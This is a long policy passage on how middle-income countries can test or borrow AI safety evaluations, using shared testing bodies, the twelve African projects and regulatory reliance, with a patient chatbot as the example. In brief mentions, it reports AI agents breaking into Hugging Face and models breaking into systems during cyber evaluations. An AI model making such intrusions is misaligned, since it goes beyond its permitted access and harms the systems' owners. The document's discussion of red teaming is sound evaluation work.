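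Frontier tests look for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models. The case for them is that a pandemic or a major cyberattack would spread beyond the country where it began, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model. There is strong evidence that models are used outside the countries that produce them. According to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), high-income countries produce 87% of notable AI models, and open-source technology lets developers elsewhere adapt them. eTrade for all, a development partnership, reports that middle-income countries generated more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. But these figures also support Orembo's argument, because they show that many people use foreign models in places where few developers have tested them.

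Most of the evidence that these models could cause a catastrophe concerns their capabilities. Open-weight models beat virologists on written questions, but the one large laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices on its main measure. Cyber risk is less hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site used by developers around the world. A small chance of an enormous loss can justify a lot of testing, even if no disaster has occurred.

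For a health ministry, the choice is fairly easy. Its decisions directly affect whether a patient gets bad advice and have almost no effect on whether someone makes a virus, so none of the ten items mentions biological weapons. A national testing institute has a harder choice because both kinds of work need the same few engineers. The Network's joint exercises covered privacy and fraud in several languages, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate the division when they describe existing institutes as concerned only with frontier models' most dangerous abilities. But the exercises tested models and simulated tools, and did not examine a welfare office or a bank. A middle-income country with no large AI developers would probably gain more by assigning its first engineers to systems its government already uses and relying on summaries from abroad for the rest. China has much more reason to run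 frontier tests itself because its companies release some of the strongest open-weight models.

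## Proposals for shared testing bodies and who would control them

Countries that rely on test summaries from abroad depend on the people who write them. Governments and researchers have proposed several shared bodies that could give these countries more say, either by testing AI for many countries or by helping them test it together.

| Body | Mandate | Money | Staff | Access to models | What exists |
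|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's joint exercises | Improve testing methods | No joint budget reported | Members' own institutes | Direct for some members, through the lead institute for others | Three published exercises |
| Rwanda's National AI Agency | Host shared testing for African countries | None reported | No numbers reported | None reported | An agency and an offer |
| Eswatini's AI standards centre | Train assessors, develop test methods, perhaps certify products | None reported | Two partner organisations | None reported | A centre, with a laboratory proposed |
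| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Share knowledge, coordinate research, help members prepare to regulate | Ministers have to agree on a funding model | A secretariat planned in Kuala Lumpur | None reported | A declaration |
| BRICS evaluation mechanism | Independent scientific evaluation of AI | None reported | None reported | None reported | A proposal by South Africa's president |
| UN AI fund | Narrow the digital divide | No figures yet | None reported | Not a testing body | A proposal |
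| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Evaluate AI in real use, develop benchmarks and purchasing guidance | None reported | Member research organisations | None reported | A network with five planned projects |

Of these, only the Network has published joint test results.

### Hosts, regions and blocs

Rwanda has made the most direct offer to host shared testing. In September 2026 its prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, told a meeting at the UN General Assembly that Rwanda's National AI Agency was ready to do so for African countries, according to KT Press, a Rwandan news site. He said that most states can't assess a frontier model and won't be able to for years, so "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". KT Press mentions no budget, staff numbers or agreement with a developer. Frontier models would also be hard to start with, because their developers decide who gets access before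 release. The agency could begin sooner with the chatbots and scoring systems that African governments are buying, since a buyer can demand access in the contract.

In Eswatini, the national standards authority and its partner AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October 2026. allAfrica reports that the centre will begin with the authority's internal operations, and that its testing laboratory is still a proposal. Certification would have to wait for validated methods, qualified people and accreditation. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that the laboratory would develop shared assessment methods and benchmarking resources. The two international standards it plans to draw on cover how organisations manage AI and its risks, so it would still need tests for products such as the health chatbot. The centre also aims to help businesses adopt AI. If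 it later certified the same businesses, it would be judging its own advice, a conflict that certifiers in other fields try to avoid.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has taken more formal steps, with its leaders adopting a declaration on an AI safety network in October 2025. The network is voluntary and non-binding, and ministers still had to decide how it would operate and who would pay for it (CADE, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*). Malaysia's digital minister said the network would work on capacity-building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards (Free Malaysia Today, *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL*, 2026). In July 2026, ASEAN's secretary-general said it would be formally established within the year (Kao, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

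Testing is not among the network's stated functions, although members could add it. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor et al., 2026) reports that Southeast Asian officials at OECD workshops wanted help putting principles into practice. The toolkit they discussed helps governments map their policies and isn't meant to assess AI performance. But the region already has some of what a testing programme would need. Singapore publishes free test software, and Malaysia has announced an AI safety institute whose duties include testing and red teaming, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*.

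Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, used the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a diplomatic group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, to propose an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. He also recommended mandatory reporting of serious incidents and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. ITWeb, a South African news site, reports the proposal but doesn't say that the summit adopted it.

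A bloc with so many potential customers could bargain with developers far better than one health ministry. However, Chinese companies build some of the models it would test, and American developers might refuse to show unreleased models to a body on which Russia and China have seats. Open-weight models would be the easiest to test first.

China's own proposals focus more on building capacity than on testing. Xi Jinping has proposed an AI "ecosystem" for BRICS, and ITWeb describes exchange programmes between Chinese researchers, the UN and developing countries. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that developing countries lacked capacity in technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting. He said that China was helping to build it through the UN (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). Exchanges could train a ministry's engineers,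 but the ministry would still need somewhere to test its chatbot.

### What New Delhi and Geneva produced

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI companies made two commitments, which Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission described as sharing data on how people use their models and developing benchmarks of performance in many languages (remarks recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). Usage data could help a ministry learn how patients phrase their questions. But as Singh described them, neither commitment gives a regulator the right to test anything.

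Research organisations from India, Brazil and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the same summit. They plan projects on multilingual benchmarks, gender-related harms, procurement, evaluation methods and health information systems. Urvashi Aneja, whose organisation Digital Futures Lab helped found the network, thinks many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that local civil-society groups can find risks that laboratory tests miss. Such groups could write excellent tests for the health ministry, but they have no legal power to make a company undergo them, so the ministry would have to require the tests through its licences or contracts.

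Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, another founding partner, warned that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate. A ministry with two engineers could spend more time in meetings than on tests if it joined four networks.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). In written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). A body that trained officials to test AI would serve both aims.

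Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants in the dialogue called for inclusive, collaborative governance and wanted to move from abstract ethics to implementation, but it reports no decision to create or fund a testing body. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that talks on a proposed UN AI fund would move into the session beginning in September and that it was too early to discuss figures. The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

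After the dialogue, the UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the commission's mandate as practical, not regulatory, and quotes Baerbock's view that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". A few ministries that want the same test would probably get it sooner by signing an agreement among themselves.

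### Deciding what to test and controlling what it runs on

A shared body could have plenty of money and engineers and still leave its members with little control. Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority, which different organisations can hold. *Design authority* is the power to decide what a test covers, how to score it and what the results mean. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computers, data, funding and model access the test depends on.

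Design authority also has two levels. Whoever sets the definitions of harm, the metrics and the scoring rules controls the framework, while a partner that writes questions within those rules controls only the content. The difference would matter to the health ministry. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation told the New Delhi meeting that the words for a pregnant woman's waters breaking, a medical emergency, can translate literally as "thrown away water". The ministry could add a question that uses the local phrase if it controlled the content. But if the host's rubric or automated judge didn't classify the phrase as an emergency, the ministry would need control of the framework to correct the scoring.

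The two kinds of authority combine in four ways. The examples below imagine the ministry working with a regional host.

| | Somebody else controls the resources | The ministry controls the resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody else decides the design** | "Extractive collaboration": the ministry translates and labels material for the host's test | "Execution without design": the ministry runs the host's test on its own machines |
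| **The ministry decides the design** | "Dependent innovation": the ministry writes a test but needs the host to run it | "Constrained independence": the ministry writes and runs the test, as far as its budget allows |

Money wouldn't help equally in all four cases. A ministry that already writes and runs its own tests could use a grant to write and run more. If a ministry only translates for the host, a larger grant on the same terms would pay for more translation.

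### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for African AI evaluations carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and then settled their disagreements.

| Project | What it examined | Who decided the design | Who controlled the resources | African participants' independence |
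|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's multilingual exercise | Safeguards in Kiswahili | Others | Others | None |
| The Network's agent exercise | Agents working in Kiswahili | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google study | Cultural bias in medical answers | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study | AI reading of fetal ultrasound scans | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | African team | Others | Partial |
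| AfroBench | 15 tasks in 64 languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model | African team | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | African team | African team | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five languages | African team | African team | High |
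| Qhala | Flaws in an OpenAI medical benchmark | African team | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review | Studies of AI in African universities | African team | None used | Of the analysis only |

Teams that controlled only the design were at most partially independent. Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti, which controlled both the design and the resources, were highly independent.

That result is partly true by definition. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without its own resources could hardly score high. They acknowledge this and call the finding a documented pattern because 12 cases are too few for statistics. The result also depends on how they classify resources. They count a charity's grant as the team's own because the charity can't take it back at will during the funded period, but they count free credits from a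 cloud company as only partly the team's own. Sunbird, which they rate "high" on independence, could still lose that independence when its grant ends.

The independent teams didn't need much computing power. Sunbird used powerful chips for about 20 hours in total, which would cost around $50 at the rental price of $2.50 an hour used earlier. The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans for that study but had no part in the analysis. They lacked the expertise and authority to do it, rather than the computing power.

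Sunbird and SAfriSenti tested models they had trained or adapted themselves, another advantage that a regulator often won't have. A health ministry usually has to test a company's closed product, as the Uhura team did with OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several of Uhura's authors worked there. The team still published its results, and Adan and colleagues describe no case in which a provider cut off one of the 12 projects. But a provider could do so, and a team that knows this might avoid publishing results that would offend its supplier.

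### Who did what in the joint exercises

To see whether this division of work was specific to Africa, Adan and colleagues coded the role of every institute in the Network's three published exercises. This produced 29 records, covering all ten members in the first two exercises and nine in the last, in which the United States did not take part. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so the other seven members have no recorded role in it.

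In the other 22 cases, institutes ran models 13 times. The leading institutes always ran models. Four institutes that weren't leading, those of Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya, contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise. All but Kenya's also ran models. Singapore ran Kenya's ten new tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides.

Canada, which also never ran a model, did much the same work for Cantonese and Farsi as Kenya did for Kiswahili. The evidence comes from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, so a missing record doesn't prove that an institute did nothing. Two of the three exercises are also among the 12 African projects, so the two sets of evidence overlap.

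### Is it a problem if countries specialise?

Kenya may not have wanted to run models. Its institute knows Kiswahili and local kinds of fraud, and Singapore's knows its own platform, so dividing the work that way could be efficient. Using a single platform also keeps the settings the same, which was hard in the pilot, when three institutes ran the same test separately.

The records partly support this view, because rich countries that presumably could have done more also took small roles. Japan helped lead the multilingual exercise and ran its own tests, but its work in the agent exercise was limited to translation, labelling, checking and analysis. The United States helped lead the pilot but later only commented on part of the second exercise.

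Specialisation is riskier for a country that has no other way to run a test. Canada's institute could surely afford to rent chips and continue testing without Singapore. Kenya's institute has no public record of its own computing power, and it might have to stop testing if the next exercise left out Kiswahili or the kinds of fraud that worry Kenyan officials.

Another risk is that nobody with the power to fix a test notices its mistakes. In the agent exercise, the automated judges were weakest in two Indian languages and Kiswahili, but India had no institute in the Network and Kenya had no control over the judges. The people best placed to find the errors had the least authority over the scoring, though Adan and colleagues can't show that this caused the errors.

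Kenya could probably have rerun its few hundred Kiswahili prompts on Gemma 2, one of the models in the multilingual exercise, for less than $100. Gemma 2 is an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one H100 chip. The exercise could have kept Singapore's run as the official one and asked every participant to repeat a sample. Participants' staff would have learned to use the software, and a translation error or a faulty setting would have been easier to spot.

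Most middle-income countries should leave critical-risk tests to specialised laboratories elsewhere, because they would gain little from building another secure laboratory. They have more reason to insist on testing the products their own ministries license, since they will need to repeat those tests after every update.

### Access that a developer can't easily withdraw

Membership of a shared body doesn't guarantee access to the models it wants to test. A published standard called AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need:

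- enough technical access, which means at least the freedom to send their own questions and ideally a view of the model's internal workings;
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests;
- enough time to do the work thoroughly;
- freedom to choose the scope and methods and to present the results.

A company would fail on nearly all of these if it gave the health ministry a login for two days, allowed only questions from an approved list and reserved the right to edit the report.

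Eight of the 12 projects had an African evaluator whom Adan and colleagues could check against AEF-1. None of the eight documented every condition, though few academic evaluations anywhere would. AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so a ministry could meet every condition this year and have no access next year.

Adan and colleagues examined the published terms of the free access programmes their projects used, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. None renews automatically, so researchers have to apply again when a project or a block of credit ends. The commercial programmes don't disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench combined support from five short-term sources, each with its own application.

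A shared body should pay for access to ordinary products. The health ministry's 1,500 test exchanges would cost tens of dollars, so accepting free credits would save almost nothing and would make the developer a donor. Even then, the developer can close the body's account, and researchers who probe models for weaknesses have reason to fear legal threats. Some have therefore called for a "safe harbour", a promise that developers won't punish testing done in good faith.

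The ministries could also use their contracts to protect the shared body's access. If ten of them put the same clause in every AI purchase contract, naming the body as an authorised tester until the contract ends, a company couldn't cut it off without breaking ten contracts. The body would need no legal powers of its own. The clause should cover the full product, including its filters and connections, and forbid the company from closing test accounts.

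Contracts of this kind give no access to a frontier model before its release. None of the 12 projects documents access to an unreleased version or to the internals of a closed model, so they produced their evidence after the developers had decided to release. A regional host could ask for early access, but a developer with no legal duty to that region could refuse it or later withdraw it. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations after break-ins by its own models. That may have been prudent, but it shows how suddenly testers can lose access. Laws in the developers' home countries would give testers firmer rights, but most middle-income governments have little influence over those laws.

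### Money that outlasts a project

All 12 African projects depended on time-limited resources. A ministry funded in the same way might have no engineers left by the time its chatbot needed retesting. Adan and colleagues therefore recommend that international bodies fund permanent institutions that have multi-year budgets, dedicated computing power and authority over their own priorities.

Earlier cooperation between developing countries had similar difficulties. Sharma and Munga (2026) write in *South-South AI Collaboration* that its success often depended on steady funding and on adapting one country's lessons to another's conditions. Brazil's agricultural research agency began teaching African partners techniques from the Brazilian savannah in the 1970s. Some of these techniques contributed to soil damage and water shortages, and farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia had to develop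 versions that used less water. India's telemedicine and distance-teaching programme for African institutions suffered from delays and confusion about responsibilities. A testing body could easily have both problems, with test questions that don't suit local patients and no agreement on who updates them.

A single host government can provide steadier funding. South Africa's science department funds the Centre for High Performance Computing, which also serves researchers elsewhere in southern Africa. Smaller countries avoid the cost of a supercomputer, but South Africa decides how much to spend and could put its own researchers first. Rwanda's offer would carry the same risk if Rwanda paid for everything.

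Governments can also control computing power without owning it. Under India's AI programme, private firms own and run about 18,000 graphics chips, while the government pays for access and decides who may use them and at what price. Few countries could afford a programme of that size, but a group of ministries could do the same with a small rental contract that lets a board of members, rather than the chip owner or the host, decide whose tests run first.

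The ministries would still have to pay the staff. Annual dues would give every member a claim to a vote, though a country in a budget crisis might stop paying. The UN fund could cover such gaps if it receives any money. Licence fees are another possible source of funding, as many medicines regulators charge companies that apply for approval. The fee should go to the shared body whether the product passes or fails, and the company shouldn't be able to choose a more lenient tester.

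### Five questions before joining

Adan and colleagues derive five conditions for a joint exercise or access programme from their framework, and judge Kenya's part in the agent exercise against them. A government can judge a new body against the same conditions. The assessments below are based on what Rwanda and ASEAN said when they announced their plans.

| Question | Kenya in the agent exercise | Rwanda's offer | ASEAN's network |
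|---|---|---|---|
| Does each member lead at least one group of tests, including the scoring? | Partly: it wrote tasks but didn't set the scoring | Open | Open: ministers had still to settle how the network would work |
| Does each member get computing power and model access directly? | No | Open: Rwanda promises to help others build ability, with no details | No testing role yet |
| Do written terms guarantee access for several years? | Not shown | No terms yet | No: the declaration is non-binding and funding was undecided |
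| Do the tests reflect local risks, with automated judges checked in each language? | Partly: local fraud tasks, but an unreliable judge in Kiswahili | An aim, with no method yet | Open |
| Can members publish separately and keep using the tests? | Partly: credit as co-authors, but no documented right to rerun or reuse | Open | Open |

Neither proposal meets any of the conditions. That is no reason to reject them, because both are unfinished and their founders can still add the missing terms to the agreements. But the existing exercise, despite its faults, partly meets three of the conditions, so a country shouldn't assume that a body closer to home will give it more control.

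Rwanda's main task would be to separate the testing body from its own government. The National AI Agency might have to report that a chatbot already used in Rwandan clinics was unsafe, or that a major investor's product had failed. Such findings would be harder to suppress if every member had a vote on the board and all members received results at the same time. Rwanda could also host engineers from other countries in its laboratory and let Kenya lead the Kiswahili tests from Nairobi.

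ASEAN starts with more technical help, so it could repeat the Network's division of work. Singapore led or helped lead all three of the Network's exercises and ran models in each. If it also supplied the platform, the rubric and the engineers for ASEAN, its neighbours might spend years translating prompts. They could avoid this by taking turns to lead, with Singapore's staff assisting. Indonesia might run a test of health chatbots one year and Vietnam a test of lending systems the next. The first attempts would probably be slower and contain more mistakes than if Singapore had done the work.

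The question about keeping the tests is the easiest to settle. The partners in LatAm-GPT, a Latin American project to build a language model, contribute data under licences that limit its use and usually leave ownership with the contributor. A testing agreement could likewise let the health ministry own its danger-sign questions and let the other members use them only for testing. It should also give each member a copy of the rubric, the code and the graded replies, so that the ministry could still test the next version of its chatbot if the host lost its funding.

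## Using another country's test results

A health ministry with no shared testing body to join can still use tests that others have run, as medical regulators already do with drugs and devices. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), explains how. Its definition of a device includes software meant for diagnosis or treatment, so much of the playbook would apply to a chatbot that advises patients on symptoms.

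### Sharing, reliance and recognition

Suppose a regulator abroad has tested and approved the chatbot. If that regulator only shares its report, the ministry gains information but has no obligation to act on it. Under regulatory reliance, the ministry gives the foreign assessment significant weight, perhaps skipping tests that the other regulator did well, but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. Under recognition, the ministry accepts the foreign decision with little or no review of its own. Recognition is mutual when each country accepts the other's decisions.

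Recognition would be risky here because the ministry could license a chatbot that nobody had tested in the national language. Reliance fits better, and Brazil's health regulator, ANVISA, already practises it. ANVISA offers a shorter review to devices that a trusted foreign authority has approved, but it can ask for more data and always makes its own decision. The device must be "essentially identical" to the approved one, with the same specifications, intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process and study results.

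A ministry may not need a new law to use another country's test results. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) cites World Health Organization (WHO) guidance that a regulator can interpret its existing rules to allow reliance on another regulator's work, unless the law rules it out. The ministry can also rely on public documents without the foreign regulator's active help.

A health ministry that relies on another country's approval of a chatbot needs to know what that approval involved. Some regulators exempt low-risk devices from registration, so a product can be on sale abroad without any official having examined it. The foreign regulator may also have relied on a third country's approval. If ten ministries relied on one another in this way, all ten health systems could end up using a chatbot that had passed only a single weak test.

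### Chemical test data

Testing one new pesticide ingredient costs a company about €21.5 million. Since 1981, a binding OECD agreement called Mutual Acceptance of Data has spared companies from repeating such tests in every country. According to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, all participating countries must accept a laboratory's data if the laboratory follows the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice.

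The guidelines set out the test methods. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* explains that good laboratory practice governs the laboratory, including how it prevents contamination, calibrates equipment and archives results. Each country monitors its own laboratories, and every ten years inspectors from other countries evaluate that monitoring. A government with good reason to doubt a laboratory can ask the laboratory's home country about it.

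The agreement covers data and leaves decisions to each government, so two countries can accept the same study of a pesticide and still disagree about whether to allow it.

The OECD puts the savings at about €309 million a year, after costs. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows where the figure comes from. Based on a survey of companies, it assumes that without the agreement a second region would reject 35% of the test data on a new pesticide. About 11 new pesticides a year enter an average of 3.5 regions, so companies would have to repeat 35% of the testing in 2.5 further regions:

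11 × €21.5 million × 0.35 × 2.5 ≈ €207 million

Pesticides therefore account for about two-thirds of the savings. The 35% figure is an estimate of what would happen without the agreement, and nobody can check it. The OECD considers it cautious, but if the true figure were 20%, the pesticide saving would fall to about €118 million.

Governments save about €2.2 million a year by using one another's written reviews of pesticides, while the whole programme costs about €8.4 million. Companies receive more than 99% of the measured savings. A full review takes 1.95 person-years, and starting from another country's review saves 1.02 person-years. So even with a thorough foreign report in a common format, a government has almost a person-year of work left to do.

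### Medicine assessments

WHO examines medicines, vaccines and other health products through a programme called prequalification. UN agencies and governments use its published results to decide what is safe to buy. Each country's own regulator must still authorise a prequalified product. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification* conservatively estimates that this takes about two years.

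WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products* offers a shorter route. National regulators receive assessment reports from WHO or a well-established regulator and aim to decide within 90 working days. Rethink Priorities puts the median time at 90 days but notes that few countries and products have used the procedure so far. Manufacturers choose whether to apply, so some of the difference in speed may reflect which products they submit. For diagnostic tests, WHO counts 41 participating authorities and 38 registrations, which took 71 days on average.

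The reports contain trade secrets, so sharing them requires the manufacturer's consent (WHO, 2018). WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* also limits access to named officials within each regulator. The health ministry could adopt both rules. It could refuse to consider a foreign approval unless the company let the foreign regulator release the full report, and promise in return that only two or three named people would read it.

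### What AI testing lacks

A pesticide is the same molecule in Brazil and Germany, but a company can change a chatbot overnight by editing its instructions, filters or documents. The developer of the underlying model can change it too. The model's version number is therefore not enough to identify the product that a foreign regulator tested.

AI testing also lacks agreed methods. The Network's guidance doesn't specify the questions or the pass mark, and in its pilot, differences in method alone changed one model's maths score by more than five points. A chemical regulator would not have to accept data from laboratories whose methods differed that much. AI testing has no international system of inspected laboratories either. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes closest, but it doesn't show that an organisation tests well.

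But AI test results are much easier to check than chemical ones. One kind of toxicity study costs about €316,000, so a government can't easily order another when it doubts the result. The ministry can resend 30 questions to an AI model in an afternoon if it has the logs and a working test account. These repeat checks could do part of the job that laboratory inspections do in the chemical system.

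Sharing results saves chemical companies money because each study is expensive. But running the ministry's danger-sign test costs tens of dollars, and most of the work is in writing the questions and grading the replies. For ordinary products, countries would therefore save more by sharing the test than by sharing its results. Foreign results are most valuable when a test is expensive, such as a laboratory trial with novices, or restricted, such as a set of secret virology questions.

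### Evidence available in late 2026

Much of the evidence a ministry could borrow is about models. A system card, for example, is a document in which a developer describes a model, the tests it ran and the risks it found.

| Evidence | Public or confidential | Use to the ministry | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' system cards and technical reports | Public | Screening the model under the chatbot | The developer tests its own product and chooses what to report |
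| Reports from the UK institute and similar bodies | Partly public | A check on the developer's claims | They mostly cover advanced models and severe risks |
| The EU AI Office's evaluations of general-purpose models | Largely confidential | Evidence from a body that can demand access | Other countries have no general right to see it |
| Disclosures under US state and city laws | Public, with some details removed | Finding out which risks a company examined | Publication doesn't always involve an independent audit |
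| The Network's joint exercises | Published reports | Warnings about particular languages and automated judges | Small samples and older models |

American law illustrates the difference between disclosure and audit. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers of frontier models publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, but it doesn't require an outside audit. New York City's law on hiring software does require audits.

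The most detailed government results are often the hardest to obtain. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay written soon after the Seoul summit of May 2024, explains that sharing is difficult because findings about a model can be commercially sensitive and affect national security, and because institutes have different legal powers. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI website, the EU has legal guarantees of access, whereas the American institute tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary agreements. The EU's AI Act does allow the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality agreement, so a ministry could seek one.

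None of this evidence assesses the chatbot itself. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties, so the ministry has no body of product assessments under the AI Act to use. If another country had already approved the chatbot as a medical device, the approval file would probably help the ministry more than any system card.

### What a transferable report must contain

"The chatbot passed 98% of safety tests" tells a foreign regulator almost nothing. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department, sets out what evaluators should disclose so that others can interpret a result and, where feasible, repeat it. For the ministry, a usable report would need to give:

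- the purpose of the test, and whether it represents ordinary patients, specialists or people trying to misuse the product;
- the exact product and model version, the date and all settings, including the hidden instructions that the company gives the model;
- the tester's access, such as a public login, an API or the model's internal workings;
- which safeguards were on during the test;
- the languages and writing style of the questions, when the testers wrote them and whether they are public;
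- the scoring rule, with the rubric for human graders or the prompt and version of an automated judge, and how often people checked the judge;
- the number of questions and a confidence interval for each main result;
- any financial or other connection between the tester and the company.

ISED asks for any settings that could change the results but doesn't list access or safeguards separately. A regulator should ask for both by name, because results for the bare model and the finished chatbot can differ widely.

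Confidence intervals can change a decision. In ISED's example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. If the ministry's pass mark were 80%, the report would not show that the model had met it. A second model with 87 correct answers would not be clearly better.

ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. The ministry would want the level meant for trusted bodies, which could include methods for getting around safeguards. ISED names the Network's members as examples of institutions that could receive this material. A ministry in a country outside the Network might have to negotiate for the same access and show that it could keep the material secure.

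### The patient chatbot

If a foreign regulator has tested the chatbot in English and sends the ministry a complete report, the ministry must first check whether it is buying the same product. Brazil's "essentially identical" rule would exclude almost every chatbot if officials applied it literally, because a local version needs its own clinic documents and its own link to appointments. It makes more sense to compare the two versions part by part and run new tests on the parts that differ.

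| Finding abroad | Does it carry over? | Local top-up test |
|---|---|---|
| No failures on 300 danger-sign questions in English | Mostly, if the model, instructions and filters match | 60 new questions in the English that local patients use |
| No results in the national language | There is nothing to carry over | All 300 questions, graded by local doctors |
| A week of red teaming obtained no patient records | Partly, because the appointments system is different | The same attacks on the local connection |
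| Correct advice on doses | Partly, because brands and treatment guidelines differ | Questions about medicines sold locally |
| Nurses answer within ten minutes | No | 50 trial messages to local nurses |
| The company reports changes promptly | Yes, if the same team is responsible | One practice notice |

The 60 English questions check for a serious mismatch, such as a filter the company forgot to install. If the local version failed 5% of the time, 60 independent questions would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of revealing at least one failure. If it failed 2% of the time, the chance would be only about 70%. The ministry should therefore return to the full English test after a single failure.

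If the check finds nothing, the ministry needs 360 danger-sign questions across the two languages instead of 600. That saves 40% of the writing and grading, minus the time spent reading the foreign report. The saving would be larger in a country where most patients write in English, and close to zero where few do.

The ministry also needs a rule for when the foreign result expires. The result should no longer count if the system gets a new underlying model, and the ministry would then wait for the foreign regulator's retest or run the full test itself. If the system gets new clinic documents, a smaller retest is enough, using the questions that depend on those documents and a sample of the rest. A new language or feature needs its own test. The ministry should also test the system with a fresh sample of questions every few months to catch unannounced changes.

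Action by the foreign regulator should also trigger a review. IMDRF suggests that regulators decide in advance whether a product withdrawn abroad remains eligible for reliance, and whether the reason matters. For the chatbot it does. If the company left the foreign market because of poor sales, the old results would still be valid, but if the regulator there found dangerous advice, the ministry should switch off advice on symptoms until it knows whether its own version has the same fault. The contract should require the company to report any action by the foreign regulator within days.

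### Common tests and the risk of dependence

Supporters of common testing think it can reduce costs without requiring every country to adopt the same law. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University study, compares China, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. It describes legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmented and uniform rules, and recommends a global benchmark for AI safety and security. It also proposes that developers disclose how a system works so that each country can judge it by its own principles. This resembles the chemical agreement, in which countries share evidence but make separate decisions.

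*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standard evaluations would help companies operate across borders even if one country made testing compulsory and another left it voluntary. It also recommends leaving room for local languages and uses.

Neither work measures the savings. Chin and colleagues studied driverless vehicles, education and data flows, so their findings may not apply directly to health. Their study was funded by SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. In chemicals, nearly all the measured savings went to companies. Patients could still benefit, because a company might not enter a small market that required its own full set of tests.

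The main objection is that a country that relies on foreign tests may never learn to run its own. IFPMA's *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization* (2025) replies that regulators keep full authority, and quotes WHO's view that reliance doesn't mean "outsourcing of regulatory mandates". IFPMA represents drug companies, which gain from faster approvals. The reply is correct about the law, but a ministry can't make much use of its legal authority if nobody there can find a mistake in the foreign report.

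Relying on another country's tests can also mean adopting its priorities. If the foreign regulator never tests for caste bias or mixed-language questions, its report won't cover them, and a busy official may not notice the gap. The source of the results can also depend on a few funders. Rethink Priorities estimates that WHO prequalification gets about half its money from Unitaid, a global health funder, and another fifth from the Gates Foundation. Countries that had given up their own expertise would struggle if such funding stopped.

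A ministry can guard against this by spending the time it saves on work that nobody abroad can do. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends that regulators focus on tasks such as monitoring harm and checking products already on the market. For the chatbot, that would mean collecting complaints, reading a sample of real conversations where the law allows it, and running the local top-up tests. The engineers and doctors who did this work could also judge the next foreign report.

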